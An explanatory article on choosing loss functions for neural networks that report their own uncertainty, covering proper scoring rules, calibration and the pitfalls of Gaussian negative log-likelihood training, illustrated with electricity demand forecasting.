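# Choosing a loss function for neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty

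## What does it mean to train a network to report its uncertainty?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training runs the network on examples, each an input paired with the outcome that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The formula for this number is the loss function, which some authors call the cost function. Most networks that predict a quantity output only a single best guess. Uncertainty quantification is the field that tries to make them also estimate how far off each guess may be. The training examples include the outcomes but not how uncertain they were beforehand, so the choice of loss function largely determines what the reported uncertainty means.

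Electricity demand makes a convenient case. Oviedo (2025), in *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks*, built a network from seven years of hourly records for the province of Córdoba, with weather, calendar and the previous day's demand among its inputs. Demand there averages about 1,157 megawatts (MW). Over 6,132 test hours the predictions missed by 38 MW on average, or 3.2%. (Oviedo picked the best of thirty training runs by its score on those same hours, which flatters the network; the average run missed by 4.3%.)

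That one figure applies to every hour of the year, although the errors vary with the time of day. When Oviedo sorted them by hour, the outlying errors stayed in a narrow range between one and nine in the morning, spread out from ten onwards, and spread furthest at the evening peak, around eight or nine. This is partly because larger loads allow larger errors. But a grid operator has to cover the error in megawatts, and a flat margin of 38 MW would most likely be too large at four in the morning and too small at eight in the evening. Operators need a figure for each hour. Under day-ahead scheduling, as *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it, they fix the reserves for a whole day before seeing any of that day's demand, and the Texas operator ERCOT sets separate requirements for each hour.

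An overall error figure can also hide which of two forecasts is safer. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) compared day-ahead forecasts for 485 low-voltage feeders in Britain. A plain average of the past week at the same time of day had the lowest overall error, 0.091 of each feeder's recent near-peak load, against 0.094 for Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model. In the hours of high demand, however, Chronos-2 had the lower error, 0.138 against 0.199. Those hours were selected by how high demand turned out to be, which can't be known in advance and tends to make forecasts look worse. An operator therefore needs an uncertainty estimate that comes with the forecast.

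### Distribution, interval or single number

A network that minimizes squared error gives, at best, the average outcome for each input. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) contrasts this with a full predictive distribution, the probabilities that the network assigns to all possible outcomes for one input. In practice, the network usually outputs the parameters of a standard distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian (the bell curve) as the most common choice, and quantiles, the values below which given shares of the probability lie, as a more flexible one. Suppose the network predicts electricity demand at eight o'clock tomorrow evening as a Gaussian with a mean of 1,400 MW and a standard deviation of 73 MW. A user can then calculate whatever the decision requires, such as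 the chance that demand exceeds 1,500 MW, which is about 8.5%.

A prediction interval gives less information, only a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For the same forecast, the 90% interval runs from 1,280 to 1,520 MW. An interval is easy to act on, and a network can output the two bounds directly, with no need to assume a bell curve. But it doesn't show how the probability is distributed between the bounds. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) illustrates this problem with toy data in which the outcomes fall into two separate clusters. The mean lies between the clusters, where outcomes are rare, and a symmetric interval around it mostly covers that gap. A demand forecast would look roughly like this for a town whose steelworks will either run tomorrow or stand idle.

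The least informative option is to report a single uncertainty number for each input, such as the expected absolute error, which is about 58 MW for the Gaussian above. This is enough to rank predictions by uncertainty and send the most uncertain ones to a person for review. Getting probabilities from it requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution. One can always compute an interval or a single number from a distribution, but recovering the distribution from either requires such an assumption.

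### Noise and ignorance

Two evenings can be equally hard to predict for different reasons. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use the usual terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as households switching their ovens on when they please, and more data would not remove it. Similarly, repeating a measurement does not make a coarse ruler more precise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If the records hold only one severe heat wave, the network has little to go on in the next. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat, where more cat pictures would help.

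Aleatoric uncertainty may be constant or vary with the input. In the model $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, $y$ is the outcome, $g$ is the true relationship, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise is homoscedastic if $\sigma^2$ is constant and heteroscedastic if it is a function $\sigma^2(x)$ of the input. Kendall and Gal expect heteroscedastic noise when a network estimates distances from photographs, where a richly textured scene should allow confident estimates and a featureless wall should not. Oviedo's errors by hour also look heteroscedastic, but each error combines noise with whatever the network failed to learn, and a plot of errors cannot separate the two.

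The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if someone measures additional features. For example, variation caused by temperature counts as noise when temperature is not an input, but much of it becomes predictable once temperature is added. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models, since a richer model may find structure in what another has to treat as irreducible. Two other papers raise harder objections. *Position* (2025) considers a case in which data have narrowed the candidates to two models, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then as large as it can be if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible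 Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor reducible with more data of the usual kind. The proof constructs a situation without noise in which no amount of such data helps, but one observation of a different kind removes the uncertainty.

The two terms still give a rough idea of whether collecting more of the same data is worth the money. But they describe an outcome relative to a set of inputs and a model, so a network that outputs a number for each has not necessarily measured two separate things in the world.

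### Calibrated and still useless

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster issues many 90% intervals, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them. The share that actually does is called the coverage. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Statisticians were studying the calibration of forecasts for yes-or-no events by the early 1980s. For forecasts of quantities, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

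Prediction intervals can easily be too wide to be useful. Valdenegro-Toro notes that an interval certain to contain the outcome has to run from minus infinity to infinity. In the benchmark *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a naive forecast's 80% intervals covered 99% of the outcomes thirty days ahead. Such intervals are miscalibrated, which we can detect by counting how many outcomes fall inside them, so Landsgesell and colleagues are a little imprecise when they write that an always-huge interval can be perfectly calibrated.

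More troublingly, a forecast can cover the right share of outcomes while ignoring useful information. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. For each day they drew a number $\mu$, representing the current state of the weather, from a standard Gaussian, and then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and states exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and states the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so coverage barely distinguishes them, but the climatological intervals were wider, at 4.65 compared with 3.29.

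The climatological forecast's interval is too wide, and its coverage also varies from day to day. The interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33, so it contains the outcome 98% of the time when $\mu$ is 0 but only about 63% of the time when $\mu$ is 2. These errors cancel on average. Similarly, a power grid operator could compute one interval from years of records and use it for every hour. That interval could be right 90% of the time and still not help the operator decide which hours need more reserve.

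### No label for uncertainty

The training data contains a target for the network's prediction but not for its uncertainty. For eight o'clock on a certain evening, the records contain an input and the electricity demand that followed, say 1,452 MW. They don't show how much higher or lower that demand might have been. If the same evening could happen a thousand times, the spread of the results would serve as the label, but it happened only once.

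One exception is *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), which uses questions that many people have answered, so the shares of their answers give a target distribution for a single input. The paper explains that when each input has only one outcome, one has to group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with how often its predictions were right. This averaging can hide differences between inputs, as the climatological forecaster shows. A shortage of data is not the only obstacle to checking individual predictions. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, when no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, one cannot verify that an ordinary deterministic forecaster is calibrated at each individual input without further assumptions about how outcomes vary with inputs. Those assumptions are usually hard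 to check.

Kendall and Gal write that "We do not need 'uncertainty labels' to learn uncertainty", since one can supervise the prediction alone and let the network learn the variance through the loss. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) treats the same fact as a deficiency: the true variance is unavailable, so learning it is unsupervised. Because the network learns uncertainty indirectly, the quantity it reports depends on the loss. Suppose that on evenings like the one above the misses follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 73 MW, and that a second network learns to predict the size of the miss. If it minimizes squared error, its best prediction is the mean size, 58 MW. If it minimizes absolute error, its best prediction is the median size, 49 MW. If it instead learns the squared misses under squared error, and the user takes the root, the result is 73 MW. All three are correct, but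 a user who sees only "uncertainty: 49" can't tell whether it is a mean, a median or a standard deviation.

### Ways around the missing label

The commonest approach is to score the whole forecast against the one outcome that occurred. Valdenegro-Toro describes the standard design for a Gaussian: a shared network with two output heads, one for the mean $\mu$ and one for the variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the density that the network gave to what happened. Up to a constant, for an outcome $y$ this is

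$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger variance lowers the second term and raises the first, so for any single outcome the best variance is the squared error. The variance becomes a measure of uncertainty only because the network uses the same weights for many inputs. Similar inputs therefore get similar variances, which have to settle near the average squared error for those inputs. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this procedure the de facto standard, and likelihood remains the usual default for predictive distributions. The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Intervals have no such default. Kabir, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Aware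 Neural Network from Similarity and Sensitivity*, say that no loss function for intervals has won wide acceptance, and the choice remains in dispute.

A similarity-based method pools past cases explicitly. To estimate the uncertainty for tomorrow evening, it collects past evenings with similar weather on similar days and measures the spread of what happened on them, perhaps by taking the range that holds the middle 90%. This needs no loss function to define the uncertainty, and a sceptical user can inspect the cases behind an interval, which a network's weights don't allow. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. Two degrees of temperature may matter a great deal in a heat wave and not at all in spring, and the more inputs there are, the fewer past cases resemble the new one in all of them. Searching the records for each new prediction is also slow, so Kabir and colleagues do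 the search once, over the training set, and then train a network to reproduce the resulting bounds.

The remaining approach is to learn from the network's own errors. It involves training an ordinary predictor, recording the size of its error on each example, and then training an error predictor, which is a second network or output head, to predict those sizes. The recorded errors serve as the uncertainty labels that the data lacks. Kabir and colleagues explain that the target should be the absolute error because, where outcomes scatter evenly around the prediction, signed errors average about zero however wide the scatter. *SLURP* (2021) is an earlier version that trains a side network to predict the main predictor's error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This approach naturally gives a single uncertainty number per input that combines noise with the predictor's own failings, which for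 many purposes is what the user wants. The estimate depends heavily on which data the errors come from. Oviedo's network had an average error of 20 MW on its training data and 38 MW on the test hours, so an error predictor trained on the training errors would have estimated the typical error at about half its real size.

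## Which losses reward an honest forecast?

A loss can be lowest for a forecast that misstates the probabilities. Suppose that rain falls on 70% of days like tomorrow, and a forecaster has to state the probability of rain, $p$. If the loss is the absolute error, the forecaster loses $1-p$ when it rains and $p$ when it stays dry. The expected loss is

$$0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p.$$

This falls as $p$ rises, so the best announcement is 100%, with an expected loss of 0.30. Stating the true 70% costs 0.42. If the loss is instead the squared error, which for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the expected loss is

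$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

On days with a 70% chance of rain, the expected squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when the network forecasts 70%, and it rises to 0.30 if the network forecasts 100%. A network that minimized absolute error would learn to forecast 100% on such days, and a user could not tell from the forecast that three in ten of them stay dry.

### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

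Let $P$ be the forecast distribution, $Q$ the true distribution of the outcome, and $S(P,y)$ the loss when the outcome is $y$. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected loss when outcomes follow $Q$. The loss is a proper scoring rule if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory, and their journal version of 2007 became the usual reference. They treat scores as rewards that a forecaster maximizes. Most recent work, including the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, flips the sign so that lower is better, which suits training. Talk of honesty comes from human forecasters, who under a strictly proper rule expect to do best by stating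 what they believe. A network has no beliefs to hide, but training moves its output towards whatever lowers the loss.

The squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome is a proper rule but not a strictly proper one. The true distribution minimizes its expected value, but so does any other distribution with the same mean. Training on this loss therefore leaves the forecast's spread undetermined.

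Yes-or-no events show why some losses are proper and others aren't. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast $p$ has expected loss $S(p,q) = q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$. For each fixed $p$, this is a straight line in $q$. Under a proper rule, the line for $p = q$ is the lowest at $q$. The lower edge of all the lines is then the curve $H(q) = S(q,q)$, and the line for each $p$ touches this curve at $q = p$ and never passes below it. The curve is concave, like a dome, because the lower edge of a set of straight lines always is.

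Conversely, any smooth concave curve $H(q)$ over the interval from 0 to 1 defines a proper loss. The loss for a forecast $p$ is the height of the curve's tangent at $p$, measured at $q=1$ if the event happens and at $q=0$ if it doesn't. The tangent's height at any other $q$ is the expected loss when the event has probability $q$. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below it, so no forecast has an expected loss below $H(q)$, and the forecast $p=q$ achieves $H(q)$. If the curve has no straight segments, each tangent touches it at a single point and the loss is strictly proper. For example, $H(q) = q(1-q)$ gives losses of $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. Under absolute error, the lowest possible expected loss follows two straight lines that meet at a peak at $q=0.5$, and everywhere except at the peak only a forecast of 0% or 100% achieves it.

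Gneiting and Raftery prove the same result for almost any kind of outcome. Apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule comes from a concave function in this way, so there are infinitely many such rules. The function $H$ is the rule's entropy, the expected loss of a perfect forecast. The gap $S(P,Q) - H(Q)$ is its divergence, the extra expected loss from forecasting $P$ when the truth is $Q$. For the Brier score in the rain example, the entropy is 0.21 and the divergence is $(p-0.7)^2$.

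A proper rule also rewards honest forecasts from a network, which makes a different forecast for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is proper exactly when the loss, averaged over inputs and outcomes together, is lowest if the forecast for each input is the distribution of outcomes given that input. For a strictly proper rule, this optimum is unique except on a set of inputs with zero probability. In principle, a network can therefore learn the spread of demand from records with only one outcome for each evening.

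### The log score

The log score is the negative log-likelihood,

$$S(P,y) = -\log p(y),$$

where $p$ is the forecast's probability or density. Minimizing its average over a training set is maximum likelihood estimation. To see that it is strictly proper, write $q$ for the true density, then add and subtract $\log q(y)$ inside the expected loss:

$$-\int q(y)\log p(y)\,dy \;=\; -\int q(y)\log q(y)\,dy \;+\; \int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy.$$

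The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. This divergence is never negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$, its negative is at most $\int q\,(p/q - 1)\,dy$, which is at most zero because both densities integrate to 1. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

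In the rain example, the entropy is 0.61, in natural logarithms. A forecast of 90% has an expected log loss of 0.76, and the difference of 0.15 is the divergence. A forecast of 100% has an infinite expected log loss, because it gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs on three days in ten. Under the Brier score, the 100% forecast has an expected loss of only 0.30.

The log score has no natural zero for forecasts of continuous quantities. Restating demand in kilowatts instead of megawatts divides every density by 1,000 and adds 6.9 to every loss. The difference in loss between two forecasts of the same outcomes stays the same, so their ranking doesn't change, but a log score on its own is little help in judging how good a forecast is.

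### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS extends the Brier score to quantities. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. For each threshold $z$, "demand will be at most $z$" is a yes-or-no event with a forecast probability, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

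where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the integral has a closed form. With $w = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard Gaussian's density and cumulative probability,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[\,w\,(2\Phi(w)-1) + 2\varphi(w) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\right].$$

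The forecast for eight in the evening has a mean of 1,400 MW and a standard deviation of 73 MW. If demand turns out to be 1,452 MW, the CRPS is about 31 MW. The score is in the units of the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value. One can therefore compare a probabilistic forecast directly with a single best guess, which would have scored 52 MW here if it were 1,400 MW. A closed form also gives exact gradients for training. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) trained networks on the CRPS to forecast temperature two days ahead at German weather stations, an early use of the score as a network's loss.

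A second way of writing the CRPS shows how it handles spread:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. If the loss consisted of that term alone, the best forecast would put all its probability on the median. The second term gives back half the average distance between draws, which is exactly enough to make the true spread optimal. A network that produces samples and has no formula for its density can estimate both terms from those samples.

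The energy score applies the same idea to several quantities at once, such as demand in all 24 hours of the next day:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,\mathbf{y}) = \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\|^{\beta} - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\|^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. With one quantity and $\beta = 1$, the energy score is the CRPS. At $\beta = 2$ it reduces to the squared error of the mean, as Landsgesell and colleagues point out, and is no longer strictly proper. The energy score is strictly proper for joint distributions, but it responds only weakly to errors in the correlations. That could matter to someone running a battery, who needs to know whether a high load at six tends to continue until eight. The variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of quantities, is more sensitive to correlations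 but isn't strictly proper.

The CRPS and the energy score belong to a family called kernel scores. Other members of the family replace the distance between two outcomes with another function of them, which must meet a mathematical condition to keep the score proper. A kernel score compares outcomes, namely the draws from a single forecast and the value that occurred. The name can cause confusion with similarity-based methods, which compare inputs.

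### Quantiles and intervals

When a network outputs quantiles, the standard loss is the pinball loss. For a forecast $r$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ it is

$$\rho_\tau(r,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-r) & \text{if } y \ge r,\\ (1-\tau)\,(r-y) & \text{if } y < r.\end{cases}$$

Suppose an operator wants the level that demand will stay below 95% of the time. The pinball loss then adds 0.95 for each megawatt of demand above the forecast and 0.05 for each megawatt below it. Raising the forecast by a megawatt lowers the loss by 0.95 when demand is higher and raises it by 0.05 when demand is lower, and these effects balance on average when demand is lower 95% of the time. At $\tau = 0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error rewards the median. This explains the rain example, because if it rains on 70% of days, the median outcome is rain. Absolute error is therefore a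 good loss for estimating a median but a bad one for estimating a probability. Integrating twice the pinball loss over all levels gives the CRPS again.

A central prediction interval consists of two quantiles. For a 90% interval, with $\alpha = 0.1$, they are at 5% and 95%. Adding the two pinball losses and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score for a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$:

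$$\text{width} + \frac{2d}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{width} = u-l, \qquad d = \max(0,\; l-y,\; y-u).$$

Here $d$ is the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, which is zero if the interval contains it.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, which is why it is also called the Winkler score. A 90% interval from 1,280 to 1,520 MW scores 240, its width, if it contains the outcome. If demand reaches 1,540 MW, the interval misses by 20 MW. The penalty is 20 times the miss, or 400, which brings the score to 640.

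Gneiting and Raftery tested the seemingly simpler criterion of choosing the narrowest intervals that have the right coverage. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps of a simulated series in which the mean and spread of the next value both depend on the current one.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
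| One fixed interval for every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three intervals have the same coverage, and the last has the smallest average width. But that interval shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain, so users would get no warning when they need one. The interval score ranks the true quantiles first, which follows from its being a proper score. A loss built only from coverage and average width, such as the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), does not prevent this fault.

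### Whether a near miss counts

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast assigns to the outcome. The CRPS also depends on how far the rest of the probability lies from the outcome. Suppose demand is 1,450 MW, and two forecasts each gave that value a probability of 20%. One put the remaining 80% on 1,400 MW and the other put it on 1,050 MW. Both have a log loss of 1.61, but the first has a CRPS of 32 MW and the second has a CRPS of 256 MW.

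Gneiting and Raftery report a disagreement about whether a loss should give credit for near misses. Atmospheric scientists thought it should, but the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should matter when judging a scientist's final conclusions. For reserve planning, the atmospheric scientists seem to have the better case, because a forecast that is off by 50 MW costs the operator much less than one that is off by 400 MW.

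Anyone who accepts Bernardo's principle has little choice but to use the log score. He showed that, under regularity conditions, it is the only proper score that depends on the density at the outcome alone, up to rescaling and terms that the forecast can't affect. The argument is short for three or more discrete outcomes. Let the loss be $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$, forecast with probability $p_i$, occurs. If the true probabilities $q_i$ are the best forecast, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot lower the expected loss, so $q_i\,s'(q_i)$ must be the same for every outcome. This holds for all sets of probabilities only if $s'(q) = -c/q$ for some constant $c$, and therefore $s(q) = -c\log q$ plus a constant. The result doesn't extend to two outcomes, where the probability of one fixes that of the other and the Brier score therefore also depends only on the probability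 of the observed outcome.

Scores that also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome are local in a looser sense. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which for one quantity is $(\log p)'' + \tfrac12\big((\log p)'\big)^2$, evaluated at $y$. Multiplying $p$ by a constant doesn't change the score, so one can train a model whose density doesn't integrate to 1. Many generative models of images rely on this property.

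The log loss and the CRPS differ most when the outcome is far from the forecast. For a Gaussian forecast, the log loss grows with the square of the error, so an outcome five standard deviations from the mean adds 12.5 to the loss and one at ten adds 50. The CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error, from 4.4 to 9.4 standard deviations for the same two outcomes. A few bad records can therefore dominate training with the log loss, but its heavy penalty also discourages a network from assigning zero probability to possible outcomes.

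The log score has another weakness with rounded data. If the records give demand in whole megawatts and the network outputs a density, the network can lower the loss without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. Gneiting and Raftery mention that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probability of each whole number, or using the CRPS, avoids the problem.

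### Plausible losses that fail

An improper loss is easy to write by accident. One example rewards the density at the outcome directly, without the logarithm. If the truth is a standard Gaussian, the honest forecast then scores 0.28 on average, while a very narrow spike at the centre scores nearly 0.40. Another example adds the stated variance to the squared error, $(y-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, and is meant to penalize both mistakes and vagueness. Statisticians have used this formula to compare models, but as a loss for forecasts it is lowest when the stated variance is zero.

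Gneiting and Raftery tested such losses on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. The runs agreed with each other too closely, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread of 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. For each forecast, Gneiting and Raftery centred a Gaussian on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to $r$ times that of the runs. They then looked for the $r$ that gave the best average score.

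All four proper scores were best when the forecast spread was multiplied by a factor $r$ greater than 1. The best factor was 1.62 for the CRPS and 2.41 for the log score, with the other two in between. The unlogged density was best at $r = 0.05$, and the probability within one millibar of the outcome, a score that meteorologists had used in practice, was best at $r = 0.02$. The spread was already too small, and using either of these last two scores to set it would have cut it by at least 95%.

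A more recent mistake of this kind comes from survival analysis, where some patients leave a study before the event of interest occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel report that researchers adapted the CRPS and the Brier score to these incomplete records, and that a 2022 paper found the adapted scores improper.

### What propriety guarantees

A strictly proper score guarantees that only the true distribution achieves the lowest possible expected loss. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025), minimizing any such score recovers the true distribution if the model can represent that distribution for every input and there is enough data. The choice among these scores then hardly matters. The optimizer must also find the minimum, and it may not. Under the Gaussian log score, for instance, a large predicted variance shrinks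 the gradient for the mean.

Real networks rarely meet these conditions. If a network can only output a bell curve but the outcomes fall into two clusters, no setting of its weights can produce the true distribution, and each score leads to a different compromise. Wessel and colleagues call it well known that the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than the log score, which is consistent with the factors of 1.62 and 2.41 above. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders even with unlimited data. With limited data, the score also influences which errors a network learns to avoid first.

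A proper loss also doesn't ensure calibration when the model is wrong. Its expected value falls when forecasts become better calibrated or more informative, so minimizing it may trade some calibration for sharper forecasts. Proper losses handle extremes particularly poorly. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another whose expected score is arbitrarily close but whose tail behaves differently. Wessel and colleagues trained simple statistical models, networks that output a distribution, and generative models to forecast wind speeds in Britain. None of them, even the more flexible ones, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibration in the tail improved the forecasts of extremes but worsened calibration for ordinary winds.

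## What does training on the negative log-likelihood do to the mean and the variance?

A strictly proper score helps only if training finds its minimum, and training on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) can stall far from it. The network then predicts the mean much less accurately than a network trained on squared error, and its errors inflate the variance it predicts for noise in the data.

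### The loss and its gradients

*Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) adds a second output, for the variance $\sigma^2$, to a network that predicts the mean $\mu$. It assumes that outcomes follow a Gaussian with this mean and variance, so the density at $y$ is $e^{-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ divided by $\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$.

Minus the logarithm of this density is the loss for one example:

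$$L = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the variance is the same constant for every input, only the squared error can change, and the method reduces to ordinary least squares. If the variance depends on the input, training adjusts both outputs according to their gradients, the slopes of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

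Each training example moves the predicted mean towards the observed outcome, with a gradient equal in size to the error divided by the predicted variance. It also raises the predicted variance if it is below the squared error and lowers it if it is above.

The loss penalizes underestimating the variance much more than overestimating it. Suppose the squared error on some kind of input is always 1. Leaving out the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, the correct variance of 1 gives a loss of 0.50. A variance ten times too small gives $\tfrac12\log 0.1 + 5 = 3.85$, and one ten times too large gives $\tfrac12\log 10 + 0.05 = 1.20$. The gradients differ even more. The slope with respect to the variance is −45 at a variance of 0.1 and 0.045 at a variance of 10, a thousand times weaker. Nix and Weigend's network in effect outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive and reduces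 the difference in gradients to a factor of ten. Training therefore quickly corrects a variance that is too small, but may take a long time to correct one that is too large.

The opposite problem arises when a network memorizes its training data. If the mean reproduces an outcome exactly, the network can lower the loss without limit by shrinking the variance towards zero. A common safeguard is to set a minimum variance. For readings of a laser's intensity, Nix and Weigend chose 0.25, because rounding alone could cause an error of 0.5.

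### Why training neglects what it fits badly

Suppose a network predicts hourly electricity demand in units of 100 MW. On a heat-wave evening its error is 1, or 100 MW, and it predicts a variance of 1. On a mild night its error is 0.01, or 1 MW, and it predicts a variance of 0.0001. Both variances equal the squared error, so neither needs to change. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, which is 1/1 = 1 for the evening and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the night. The night's gradient is therefore a hundred times larger, even though its error is a hundred times smaller. If the loss were half the squared error, the gradients would be 1 and 0.01.

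Once the variance matches the squared error, the magnitude of the mean's gradient is one divided by the size of the error, so the examples with the largest errors have the least influence on the mean. This is reasonable if demand on heat-wave evenings really is that unpredictable. But early in training, the error may be large only because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet. The variance then rises to match the error, those evenings lose influence, and the pattern stays unlearned. Hours that the network already predicts well gain influence as their variances shrink. Seitzer and colleagues show that the mean's gradient is proportional to the gradient of the squared error on a data set resampled with probabilities proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.

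"On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks" shows that training on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can leave the mean badly fitted even on a very easy task, the sine curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, while one trained on the NLL still fitted the curve badly after 10 million.

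The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a predicted variance that matched its errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so little pushed the fit away from it. The network then began to fit the curve from the left. The predicted variance fell there, and the rest of the curve had less influence on training. In the badly fitted region, an example's effective chance of being sampled dropped to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. Seitzer and colleagues also tried other optimizers for 2 million updates each, but the typical error never fell below 0.1, ten times the noise. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat.

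Sparse data can have the same effect. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) generated 500 examples of a noisy curve, with 498 in one interval and one isolated point on either side of it. The network trained on the NLL soon fitted most of the data but missed one isolated point by a wide margin. It then raised the variance there and never learned to fit the point. A network with the same capacity for the mean, trained on squared error, fitted both isolated points. A network trained on the NLL would run a similar risk with demand records that include a single severe heat wave.

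Nix and Weigend had already warned of this problem before 2022. They noted that training tends to treat inputs with large early errors as noisy and discount them, and they proposed a remedy.

### β-NLL: weighting each example by its variance

Seitzer and colleagues' own remedy, β-NLL, takes three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary NLL for each example.
2. Raise the predicted variance to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and treat the result as a fixed number.
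3. Multiply the example's loss by that number.

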